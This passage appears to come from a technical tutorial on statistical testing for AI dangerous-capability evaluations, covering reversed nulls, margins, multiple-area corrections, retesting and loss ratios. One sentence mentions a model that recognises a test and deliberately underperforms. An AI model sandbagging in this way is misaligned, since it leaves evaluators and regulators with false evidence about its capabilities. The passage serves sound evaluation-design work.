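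*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used an equivalence test to check whether scaffolds, the software developers wrap around a model to help it carry out tasks, change the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and analysed 60,112 responses. He set the equivalence limits at ±2 percentage points before collecting the data.

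One scaffold, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. It lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points, from 75.9% to 75.1%. The effect was statistically significant, with a p-value of 1.7% after Holm's correction. But the 90% interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points, entirely within the limits, so the effect was also equivalent to zero for the study's purposes. These results are compatible because the significance test showed that there was probably some effect, and the equivalence test showed that it was small.

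A study can also show neither a significant effect nor equivalence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports an odds ratio with an interval from 0.42 to 1.04. The interval includes 1, so the effect is not significant. But it also extends below the study's lower equivalence limit of 0.5, so equivalence is not shown. The Hong trial also shows neither if the equivalence limit is a doubling.

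Equivalence on average can hide differences between models. With ReAct, the share of safe responses fell by 2.8 points for Mistral Large 2 and rose by 2.4 points for Llama 4, and both estimates are outside the 2-point limits. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. An evaluator deciding whether to release one model needs a bound for that model, even if the pooled interval is narrow.

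A two-sided test made sense for Gringras because a scaffold could distort a safety score in either direction. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator needs to show only that the success rate is not too high, so a one-sided test is usually the right form. With a threshold of 50%, a model that solves 5% of the tasks is well below the threshold but would fail an equivalence test centered on it.

### The margin

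A model just below the threshold is safe by definition, but the reversed test will rarely clear it. With a 50% threshold and 100 tasks, the evaluator clears a model whose true rate is 49% only 7% of the time, barely more often than a model exactly at the threshold. Adding tasks helps, but the number needed to clear the model reliably grows without limit as its true rate approaches 50%.

The evaluator therefore has to choose a margin, the distance between the level that counts as dangerous and the level at which a safe model should be cleared. (In drug trials, "margin" usually means the limit itself.) If the threshold is *p*₀ and the evaluator wants to clear models at *p*₁, the number of tasks needed is

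*n* = [(*z*α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *z*α is 1.645 for a 5% significance level, and *z*β is 1.282 for 90% power. For a model at 40%, (1.645 × 0.5 + 1.282 × 0.49)/0.1 is about 14.5. Squaring the unrounded value gives 210.3, so the evaluator needs 211 tasks to clear the model.

| True success rate | Margin | Chance of clearing with 100 tasks | Tasks needed for a 90% chance |
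|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1 point | 7% | 21,406 |
| 45% | 5 points | 26% | 853 |
| 40% | 10 points | 64% | 211 |
| 35% | 15 points | 92% | 92 |
| 30% | 20 points | over 99% | 50 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of tasks, so a developer who wants to release models close to the threshold needs a much larger test. For biology tasks that experts must write and grade by hand, 853 may be too many, and then developers will usually have to add unnecessary safeguards to models at 45%.

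Results near the threshold also call for caution for reasons unrelated to sample size. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses "inability" arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to do serious harm. It considers them good evidence for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in them should decrease as test results approach the threshold. For example, better prompts could raise a model's score from 48% to 52%, and running more tasks with the old prompts would not reveal this.

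The margin should be explicit because the threshold may already include a safety allowance. If a developer has set the threshold at 50% because real danger starts at 60%, a reversed test with a 10-point margin adds a second allowance. This may be sensible, but the people who set the threshold and the people who design the test should know about each other's allowances.

### Three possible verdicts

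An evaluator can run both one-sided tests on the same data, which produces three possible verdicts. With 100 tasks, a score above 58.2% shows that the model is above the threshold, a score below 41.8% shows that it is below, and any score in between is undetermined.

Undetermined results will be common for the models that matter most. A model exactly at 50% gets one 90% of the time, a model at 45% gets one 74% of the time, and a model at 40% gets one 36% of the time.

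The policy has to specify in advance what happens to these models. If it treats them as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, the evaluator is in effect using the above-threshold null. If it lets developers release them without extra safeguards, the evaluator is in effect using the below-threshold null, regardless of which null it reports using.

A policy can also require temporary safeguards while the evaluator runs more tasks. This is reasonable, but the evaluator can't keep adding tasks until the model passes. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 tasks, tests at the 5% level, and runs another 100 if the model does not pass. If the second test uses all 200 results, again at the 5% level, the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to about 8%. With up to five such tests, it rises to about 13%.

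A sequential test avoids this problem because its stopping rule allows for repeated looks. After every task, the sequential probability ratio test compares two true success rates, here 40% and 50%. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, because failures are more likely at 40%, and each success multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 18 and stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to about 0.11. These limits are set for a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at 50% and a 90% chance of clearing one at 40%.

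Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that, for a model that lacks the capability, a test of this type can cut the average number of trials by up to 40% without weakening the guarantees. The saving is similar in the running example, where a standard approximation gives an average of about 120 tasks for a model at 40%, compared with 211 in a fixed test. But individual runs can last longer than 211 tasks. If the evaluator can never exceed a fixed number, the result from *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* means that no sequential test will have more power than the simple count. The saving is most useful when each task is expensive and the evaluator can grade it before starting the next.

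### Rare behaviours and clean results

For some behaviours, a threshold of 50% would be much too high. If a model finds a way into a protected system in 1% of attempts, an attacker can let it try hundreds of times. Evaluators often see no successes in such tests, but that alone doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). After 100 trials without a success, the upper bound is about 3%, so the evaluator cannot exclude a rate of 1%. A model with a 1% rate would have no successes in 100 trials 37% of the time. Excluding that rate requires 299 trials without a success, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

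Observing no errors in a small sample can be enough to show that an error rate is below a threshold, if the threshold is high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* tested its evaluation method on 20 components where there was nothing to find and recorded no false positives. The upper bound on the false-positive rate was 13.9%, below the 20% limit set in advance, so the paper declared the method safe in this respect. It noted that this did not mean the method never gives false positives.

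Requiring zero successes, however, is a poor way to clear safe models. With a threshold of 1%, a model whose true rate is 0.1% would have at least one success in 299 trials, and so would not be cleared, about 26% of the time. If the evaluator runs 473 trials and allows one success, the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true rate is 1% is still at most 5%, but the chance of failing to clear the model at 0.1% falls to 8%.

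Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often existing safety benchmarks would give a clean result for a model that does produce harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would give a clean result 0.5% of the time if the model's rate of harmful output were 1%, 59.4% of the time if it were 0.1%, and 94.9% of the time if it were 0.01%. Even the largest benchmark she examined, with 2,100 items, would give a clean result 12.2% of the time at a rate of 0.1%.

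Kaur also worked out how many clean trials a developer needs to support different claims. Some of these claims are about the odds that the model's rate is the stated one rather than half of it.

| Claim based on a clean result | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds have shifted twofold toward safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model at this rate would give a clean result less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
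| The odds have shifted tenfold toward safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have shifted a hundredfold toward safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Comparing a rate with half that rate takes many trials because the two are hard to tell apart. If the alternative were that the model never produces the harm, a tenfold shift at a rate of 1% would take about 230 clean trials instead of 458. The size of the shift to require depends on how bad each of the two errors would be and on what the evaluator believed beforehand. A later section explains Kaur's formula for it.

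Kaur's figures show that if a model gives no harmful outputs on AdvBench, its developer can make strong claims about harms that would appear in 1% of responses. For a harm that would appear in 0.01% of responses, the same result supports only an upper bound of about 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur argues that developers should publish that bound instead of reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

### What counts as a trial

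All these numbers assume independent trials, but benchmark items often are not independent. Authors tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of similar items in a group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur recommends this figure only as a rough guide and suggests modelling the correlation directly to get a proper bound.

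Pseudoreplication means treating related observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run and claims a sample of one million, when the run is one observation. Capability testers can make the same mistake with expert attacks. If a specialist tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different person or random seed.

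One good campaign can still provide stronger evidence than a large benchmark. Suppose experts succeed 90% of the time against models that have a dangerous capability and 10% against models that do not. One failure then shifts the odds ninefold toward safety, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe model. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this if the harmful rate were 0.1%.

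It is hard to know whether the experts would succeed 90% of the time. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability. Developers often have such a model but almost never report its result. Without that result, an evaluator can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak prompting, and the reversed test would clear the model either way. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms creates the same problem, which a positive control can't rule out because the reference model may behave differently.

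## Which corrections a reversed null needs

An evaluator who starts from the above-threshold null has to clear the model in ten areas, but the ten reversed tests usually don't need the same correction as ten ordinary ones. The correction depends on whether the evaluator will act after a single success or only if every test succeeds.

### One success or all of them

Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests and acts if at least one rejects its null. Statisticians call this a *union-intersection test*. Its overall null is that all ten individual nulls are true (an intersection), and any one rejection is enough to reject it (a union). Every extra test is another chance to act wrongly, so each has to use a stricter significance level. Flagging works this way under the below-threshold null if a single flag stops a release.

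In an *intersection-union test*, the evaluator acts only if all ten tests reject. The overall null is that at least one individual null is true. For a model awaiting release, this means the model is at or above the threshold in at least one area. The evaluator rejects this null only if the model tests below the threshold in all ten areas, so an extra test is another chance to hold the model back.

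The names "intersection-union" and "union-intersection" are easy to mix up, but the union-intersection method needs stricter individual tests. The statistician Roger Berger set out the intersection-union method in a 1982 paper, *Multiparameter hypothesis testing and acceptance sampling*. In a later exchange of blog posts, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), he corrected readers who had credited him with the union-intersection method.

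A company can use both kinds of test in one decision. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. At least one "success" measure, such as minutes of music played, has to improve, and every "guardrail" measure has to pass a non-inferiority test. Spotify divides alpha among the success measures because only one has to improve, and tests each guardrail at the full alpha because all have to pass. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that Bonferroni and similar corrections are designed for the rule "act if any test succeeds" and are typically wrong for other rules.

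### Why clearing every area needs no correction

The proof is short. Suppose the model is at or above the threshold in at least one area, and call one such area cybersecurity. The evaluator releases the model only after clearing all ten areas, so a release requires clearing cybersecurity. Therefore

P(release) ≤ P(clear cybersecurity) ≤ 5%

The first inequality holds because clearing all ten areas can't be more likely than clearing cybersecurity. The second follows from the significance level of the cybersecurity test. The argument doesn't involve the other nine areas, so it works for any number of areas and any dependence between their results.

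The evaluator can't relax the 5% level either. If the model is exactly at the threshold in cybersecurity and very weak everywhere else, it will pass the other nine tests almost every time, so the chance of a wrong release is very close to 5%. The chance is lower when the model is dangerous in more areas. If it is at the threshold in two areas and those test results are independent, the chance is at most 0.25%.

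Because the rule is so strict when several areas are dangerous, statisticians have looked for more powerful tests. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that such tests exist in some settings, but their rejection regions are non-monotone and can lead to counterintuitive conclusions. In capability testing, an evaluator using such a test might clear one model and refuse to clear another that scored lower in every area, which would be hard to defend to the second model's developer.

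Equivalently, the evaluator can report the largest of the ten p-values as the p-value for the whole model. If the model solves 30 tasks in each of nine areas and 43 in the tenth, the largest p-value is about 8%, and the evaluator does not clear the model, however small the other nine are. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) uses the same method for an AI system that checks a safety step in videos of surgery. The paper takes the largest p-value across several groups of videos, including those defined by equipment vendor and country, to test whether the error rate is too high in any group.

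Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, prove the same result for developers who want to replace a model with an updated version that isn't much worse on any of several kinds of task, called slices. They also simulate both nulls with an updated version that is slightly worse than the permitted limit on one slice and better than the old model on the others, using 512 observations per slice. A rule that released the update unless a test detected harm, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of slices, released this harmful version 92.7% of the time with one slice, 98.9% with eight and 99.7% with 32. The reversed rule, which tested every slice at 5% with no correction, released it 2.9% of the time with one slice and 2.6% with eight or 32.

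The harm was so close to the limit that any test for it would have missed it most of the time, which explains the 92.7%. The correction raised this figure to 99.7%, as in the running example.

Under the reversed null, a developer can't make a dangerous model easier to release by adding tests in areas where the model is weak, but leaving an area out does make release easier. The guarantee covers only the areas tested, so someone other than the developer should probably have a say in choosing them.

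### The price in false alarms

A safe model now has to pass ten tests, and it can fail any of them by chance. The table assumes that the ten results are independent and that the model has the same true success rate in every area.

| True success rate | Chance of clearing one given area at the 5% level | Chance of clearing all ten, each at 5% | Chance of clearing all ten, each at 0.5% | Tasks per area for a 90% chance of clearing all ten, each at 5% |
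|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99% | 95% | 54% | 89 |
| 35% | 92% | 45% | 2% | 165 |
| 40% | 64% | 1% | under 0.1% | 382 |

With 100 tasks per area, an evaluator would almost never release a model at 40%, even though it is ten points below the threshold in every area. The fourth column shows the effect of an unnecessary Bonferroni correction, which lowers the cut-off from 41.8% to 37.1%. Even a model at 30% would then fail nearly half the time.

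The Bonferroni correction at least errs on the side of caution, cutting the chance of a wrong release from 5% to 0.5%. But someone who wants a 0.5% limit should choose it because of how bad a miss would be, and should want the same limit when testing a single area. Bonferroni makes the limit depend on how many areas are on the list.

The power of each test does need adjusting. Schultzberg and colleagues show that if a decision requires all *M* tests to succeed, the planner can guarantee the overall power by dividing the acceptable chance of failure by *M*. In their example, ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, all pass less than 11% of the time. In the running example, a 90% chance of clearing all ten areas allows a 10% chance of failure, so each test should have 99% power. For a model at 40%, the sample-size formula from the previous section gives 385 tasks per area. If the areas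 are independent, 98.95% power is enough, because 0.9895¹⁰ is about 90%, and the number falls to 382. Testing a single area with 90% power would need 211 tasks.

The number of tasks needed in each area rises slowly as the number of areas grows, from 382 with ten independent areas to about 543 with 100. The total number of tasks is a bigger problem, because ten areas already require 3,820.

The table also shows close to the worst case for each success rate, for two reasons. First, models are rarely equally near the threshold in every area, and only the areas near it greatly reduce the chance of passing. A model at 40% in cybersecurity and 20% in the other nine areas would pass 64% of the time, the same as if the evaluator had tested cybersecurity alone. Second, positive correlation between the results raises the chance of passing. If all ten results always agreed, a model at 40% in every area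 would pass 64% of the time instead of 1%.

Still, a test with too few tasks may never clear any model. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on image classifiers for handwritten digits, including an update that improved average accuracy. The procedure returned the old model in every run because there were too few data to show that the new one was acceptable on every slice. Keeping the old model was harmless in that case, but a developer who could not clear a new frontier model would have to add safeguards or delay the release.

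### Separate claims about single areas

The proof covers a single joint decision, so it doesn't apply when each area is decided separately. Suppose a developer removes safeguards in whichever areas the evaluator clears and keeps them in the rest. Clearing one area is then enough to change what the developer does. If the model is exactly at the threshold in all ten areas, the evaluator will wrongly clear at least one 40% of the time.

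Whether to correct for running many tests depends on what the evaluator promises. If the evaluator promises only that each area has at most a 5% chance of a wrong clearance, no correction is necessary. If the evaluator promises that the whole list of cleared areas is free of errors 95% of the time, each test has to use a significance level of 0.5%. This lowers the chance of clearing a given area for a model at 40% from 64% to 28%. The second promise is more useful to a reader who will look through the list and rely on any entry.

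In addition to the exact tests for a single capability described in the previous section, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. Bonferroni is appropriate when a developer claims separately that each capability is absent, but it is unnecessary for the single claim that all of them are absent if the developer will act only when every test rejects its null.

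The Simes test compares the ranked p-values with the same limits as Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. If any p-value is within its limit, the test rejects the overall null that the model is dangerous in *all* ten areas. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni as a test of that null, but it is guaranteed to control the false-positive rate only under independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. Rejecting the overall null shows only that the model is below the threshold in at least one area, which is not a reason to release it. An evaluator who wants to identify the safe areas needs an extension of the Simes test, such as Hommel's method.

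### Retesting until a pass

Given the low pass rates in the table, a developer whose safe model has failed will understandably want another try. But if the evaluator keeps retesting with fresh tasks and accepts the first pass, the model again needs only one success to pass. A model exactly at the threshold in one area and very weak in the others would pass at least one of two independent attempts about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten 40% of the time. These rates are the same if the evaluator retests only the failed area.

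Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as the end of the attempt. A developer who repairs the model and tries again needs new data or a sequential design fixed in advance. New data keep the next test valid on its own, but the chance of a wrong release over the whole series can still exceed 5%. To keep it at 5%, the plan has to limit the number of attempts and divide alpha among them, for example by allowing two attempts at 2.5% each.

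### Picking a favourable prompt or checkpoint

Trying several prompting methods also gives a model several chances to pass. If the evaluator tests three independent methods at the 5% level and clears the model when any one gives a low enough score, a model at the threshold under all three will pass 14% of the time. Testing each method at 5%/3 would bring this back to about 5%.

That correction solves the smaller problem. The larger one is that the evaluator treats a low score from weak elicitation as evidence about what the model can do. Suppose the model's true rate is 60% with good prompts and 30% with poor ones. With the poor prompts, the evaluator would clear it over 99% of the time at the 5% level and about 98% of the time at 5%/3. The smaller alpha hardly helps because the model's true rate with those prompts really is below 50%.

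The evaluator should instead require the model to pass under every prompting method. This is the same as comparing the model's highest score with the cut-off, and it needs no correction. An option that takes less testing is to find the strongest method on one set of tasks and then run a single test with that method on fresh tasks.

Choosing among several versions of a model creates the same risk. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests many harmful versions on the same data and releases any that passes. With 100 versions and no correction, the developer released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing alpha by the number of versions reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one version using separate development data and testing only that one also kept the error rate at its target. In the running example, a developer who could choose among four checkpoints, all exactly at the threshold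 in one area, would have a 19% chance of finding at least one that passes if the results were independent.

### Checkpoints in a fixed order

Developers often need a verdict on each checkpoint as training proceeds, for example to decide whether to continue without stronger safeguards. Although these verdicts are separate claims, they need no correction if the evaluator fixes the order in advance, tests each checkpoint at 5%, and stops clearing checkpoints at the first failure.

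To see why, suppose at least one checkpoint in the sequence is at or above the threshold, and take the first such checkpoint in the testing order. All the checkpoints before it are below the threshold, so clearing them is not an error. The checkpoints after it can be cleared only if this one has been. So the evaluator can't wrongly clear any checkpoint without wrongly clearing this one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. As before, this holds however the results depend on one another.

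The same guarantee holds for any order the evaluator chooses before seeing the results, whether or not capability rises during training. But the order affects power. Suppose four checkpoints have true rates of 20%, 30%, 35% and 40% in one area, and the evaluator tests each on 100 fresh tasks. Going from weakest to strongest, the evaluator almost always clears the first checkpoint and clears the last 59% of the time. In the opposite order, the evaluator clears even the 20% checkpoint only 59% of the time, because the other three have to pass first. With a Bonferroni correction over the four checkpoints, the evaluator would clear the checkpoint whose true rate is 40% only 40% of the time.

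The evaluator can combine the rules for checkpoints and areas by requiring each checkpoint to pass in all ten areas under all three prompting methods before moving on to the next. All 120 tests then use the 5% level and the 41.8% cut-off, and the chance of wrongly clearing any checkpoint is still at most 5%. Under the below-threshold null, a Bonferroni correction for the same 120 tests moved the cut-off for flagging to 66.7%.

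### The maximum safe dose

Toxicologists use the same method to find the highest dose of a substance that they can call safe. Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, start with the lowest dose and check whether its effect is within a stated limit of a placebo's. If it is, they move to the next dose, and they stop at the first dose that fails. The last dose to pass is the maximum safe dose that the study can support. Hsu and Berger show that this method needs no correction for multiple tests.

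Their procedure begins with a positive control, a group given a treatment known to have an effect. If the researchers can't distinguish this group from the placebo group, the study isn't sensitive enough, and they stop before declaring any dose safe. Before testing the first checkpoint, an evaluator could copy this step with the kind of reference model that Kaur recommends.

Hsu and Berger applied the method to a rat study that scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had used in judging whether growth hormone given to cows made milk unsafe. Rats received one of three oral doses of a related growth factor, and a positive-control group received it by infusion under the skin. The scientists tested the null that each group was the same as the untreated group, correcting for multiple comparisons. They found a significant difference for the infusion but not for the oral doses, and treated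 this as part of the evidence of safety. Hsu and Berger object that, by this standard, a small and sloppy experiment with a strong positive control could show that any substance is safe.

Hsu and Berger reanalysed the rats' spleen weights with the reversed null and a limit of 25, about 17% of the average in the untreated group. The stepwise method put the effects of all three oral doses within about 20 of zero, so all three passed. With the standard correction for multiple comparisons, the intervals extended as far as 29, which would not have shown that the doses were safe. The original study gave no limit, and Hsu and Berger assumed theirs afterwards, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that the milk is safe.

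### When one failure stops everything

With a fixed order, one unlucky result blocks every later clearance. If ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 35% in a single area, the evaluator has an 8% chance of failing to clear the first and therefore clearing none, although all ten are safe. The chance of clearing all ten is 45%. If each checkpoint must pass in ten independent areas, the first fails 55% of the time, so a developer planning to use this method needs far more than 100 tasks per area.

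After a failure, the developer may want to train a little longer and test the next checkpoint anyway. If the evaluator can clear that checkpoint, the proof no longer applies, because each new checkpoint gives the developer another chance to pass.

*Learn then Test* (2021), a paper on controlling the error rates of machine-learning systems, offers a partial remedy. The evaluator chooses several starting points in advance and divides alpha among them. With two starts, at the first and sixth checkpoints, each test uses a level of 2.5%, and the second run begins even if the first has a failure. In the example with ten checkpoints at 35%, this lowers the chance of clearing none of them from 8% to 2%, but also the chance of clearing all ten from 45% to 23%.

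With a second start, the evaluator might also clear the sixth checkpoint after failing to clear the third. The error guarantee still holds, but this result is awkward if capability normally grows during training, and toxicologists use a fixed order to avoid such results. A developer who chooses this option should decide beforehand whether the later clearance will count.

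## Setting error rates from the costs of false alarms and misses

The tests described so far cap the rate of one type of error at the conventional 5%. Neyman's rule determines which error to cap, but not at what rate. To justify a choice of error rates, an evaluator also needs to quantify how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the probability, before the test, that the model was dangerous.

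### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability, after the evaluator has seen the score, that the model is dangerous. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) and by the cost of a false alarm gives

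[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *L* > 1

Here *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of danger, and the *loss ratio* *L* is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. With *L* = 1, the evaluator flags the model when danger is more likely than not. With *L* = 100, the evaluator flags it when the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

To apply the rule to one area of the running example, suppose the model's true success rate is either 40% (safe) or 60% (dangerous). Before the test, it had a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9. A success is 1.5 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the safe one (0.6/0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely from the safe one. So *s* successes in 100 tasks multiply the odds of danger by 1.5²ˢ⁻¹⁰⁰.

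With 53 successes, the multiplier is 1.5⁶, or 11.4, and the odds of danger become 11.4/9, or about 1.3, so an evaluator with *L* = 1 flags the model. With 52 successes, the odds are 0.56, and the same evaluator clears it.

| Loss ratio (*L*) | Flag at this many successes or more | Chance of a false alarm (model at 40%) | Chance of a miss (model at 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 50 | 3% | 2% |
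| 100 | 48 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 45 | 18% | 0.1% |

Raising *L* from 1 to 100 lowers the cut-off by only five successes, but the two error rates change places.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (*L* = 100), flagging every model without testing is better than testing with the Bonferroni cut-off. In units of one false alarm, the average cost per model is about 0.11 with a cut-off of 48 and about 0.6 with a cut-off of 53. The Bonferroni cut-off for ten areas, 63, misses about seven in ten dangerous models, and its average cost is about 7. The average cost of flagging every model is 0.9.

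### The costs behind a Bonferroni cut-off

The same arithmetic, run in reverse, gives the loss ratios for which a given cut-off would be the best choice. The table shows these ratios for three cut-offs from earlier sections, with the same 10% prior and two possible success rates.

| Test | Flags at | Loss ratios for which this is best |
|---|---|---|
| Below-threshold null, Bonferroni over ten areas | 63 | 1/4,200 to 1/1,900 |
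| Below-threshold null, no correction | 59 | 1/160 to 1/73 |
| Above-threshold null at 5% | 42 | 5,900 to 13,300 |

In this model, the Bonferroni cut-off suits only someone who thinks a false alarm is roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as bad as a miss. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad could still defend it, but only if they put the prior probability of danger between 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 38,000. The rule depends on the loss ratio and the prior odds only through their product, so a low value of one can make up for a higher value of the other.

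Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, describe the same presuppositions in words. They argue that Bonferroni's method makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false positives are so much worse than false negatives that a power of a few percent is acceptable. Both conditions also have to hold for everyone with a stake in the result. That is hard to claim for a capability test, because a delay hurts the developer while an attack would hurt other people. Greenland and Hofman recommend working out the hidden costs behind any statistical method, because many standard procedures favour one party.

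The extreme ratios in the table depend on the two assumed success rates. A model at 40% almost never scores 53, let alone 63, so it doesn't need a cut-off as high as 63 to avoid a false alarm. Suppose instead that the safe model is just below 50%, the case the correction mainly protects. The Bonferroni cut-off is then best for someone who thinks a false alarm is two to three times as bad as a miss, and a developer could reasonably hold that view. The implied ratio for the reversed test changes just as much. If the dangerous model is exactly at 50% and the safe one at 40%, the cut-off of 42 is best for an *L* between 30 and 45 instead of several thousand. Anyone who quotes an implied loss ratio should therefore state the success rates behind it.

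### Belief and decision

Greenland and Hofman were responding to *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019), which used a Swedish study of 277 people as its example. The study tested whether changes in the food supply during grandparents' early lives affected their grandchildren's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. It split the data into eight groups, by type of grandparent and sex of grandchild, and found one significant effect (p = 0.04), for paternal grandmothers and granddaughters. The study's title reported that result. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, objected that the study should have corrected for 24 tests, the eight main ones and 16 follow-ups.

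Sjölander and Vansteelandt point out that, by this reasoning, a researcher could make any finding lose statistical significance by adding enough secondary tests, and that the usual theory gives no principle for deciding which tests belong in the family. They propose considering the probability that each hypothesis is true. A second test changes that probability only if the two hypotheses, or the two sets of data, are related, so unrelated tests need no adjustment, however many there are. For related tests, they suggest reporting ordinary p-values and using judgement to weigh the results together.

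Greenland and Hofman thought this informal adjustment was too close to no adjustment. They argued that when hypotheses depend on one another, a formal model can use the dependence to improve every estimate, and that intuition is inadequate for large searches. They also objected that the proposal neglected the costs of errors, which any conclusion or decision has to take into account.

In their *Authors' reply*, Sjölander and Vansteelandt agreed that costs are essential for decisions but said they had been writing about belief. The consequences of announcing an effect should not change whether one p-value of 0.04 among eight is a good reason to believe in it.

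Greenland and Hofman have the stronger argument for capability tests, because such a test ends in a decision and someone has to supply the costs of false alarms and misses. But the distinction between belief and decision is still useful, because if an evaluator publishes the strength of the evidence separately from the verdict, a developer and a regulator with different loss ratios can both use the evidence.

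### When the number of tests matters

Suppose that the areas are independent and that each missed danger and each false alarm adds its own loss. The total expected loss is then the sum of the expected losses in the ten areas, and the evaluator minimises it by minimising the expected loss in each area. With *L* = 100, the best cut-off in cybersecurity is 48 whether the evaluator tests one area or a hundred. More tests produce more errors in total, but changing the cut-off would only increase the total expected loss.

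The one good reason to raise the cut-off as the list of areas grows is that each area may need a lower prior chance of being dangerous. If each of ten independent areas has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 65%. An evaluator who thinks 10% is right for the model as a whole has to give each area a prior chance of about 1%. The best cut-off then rises from 53 to 56 for *L* = 1, and from 48 to 50 for *L* = 100. This adjustment depends on a belief about the model, so a developer cannot raise the cut-off by adding tests in areas where the model is obviously weak.

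Losses do not add up area by area if the developer has to release or hold back the whole model and one dangerous area is enough to make the release harmful. Suppose that, after testing, each of ten independent areas has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. With *L* = 100, the threshold for action is a 0.99% chance of danger, so the evaluator would clear any one of these areas alone. But the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, so the evaluator should not clear the model. Even with only two such areas, the combined chance would be just over the threshold.

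In the running example, with a 10% prior in each area, the evaluator would clear a single area at 47 successes or fewer. If the model had the same score in all ten areas, the evaluator should clear it for release only at 44 or fewer. Extra areas therefore make release harder, whereas a Bonferroni correction with the below-threshold null makes release easier. Extra areas matter less if dangers tend to occur together. In the extreme case where either all ten areas are dangerous or none is, the total risk stays at 0.5%.

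This result is compatible with the earlier proof that clearing every area needs no correction. If a model is dangerous in any area, the proof caps its chance of release, regardless of how common such models are. A longer list of areas gives a model more ways to be dangerous, so an evaluator who counts costs has more reason for caution before seeing any scores.

### Pooling related tests

A model's abilities in different areas are related, so an evaluator who analyses each area alone discards information. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of public leaderboards, which usually score each domain separately even though performance is strongly correlated across domains.

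A *hierarchical model* uses the correlation. It treats the true success rates in the ten areas as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the data. Each area's estimate then moves toward the common mean:

estimate = *w* × (the area's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (the mean of all areas)

The weight *w* is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the typical spread of true rates between areas and SE is the standard error of one score. If the areas differ greatly, *w* is close to 1 and each estimate stays near that area's own score, but if they barely differ, every estimate ends up near the mean. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

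Suppose the spread and the standard error are both 5 percentage points, so that *w* is one half. The model solves 47 tasks in cybersecurity and 58 in each of the other nine areas, for a mean of 56.9. The pooled estimate for cybersecurity is about 52%. The strong results in the other areas make the cybersecurity score a reason for concern, even though it is below the 50% threshold. If we treat the mean and spread as known, the chance that the true cybersecurity rate is at least 50% is about 71%, compared with 27% from the cybersecurity score alone.

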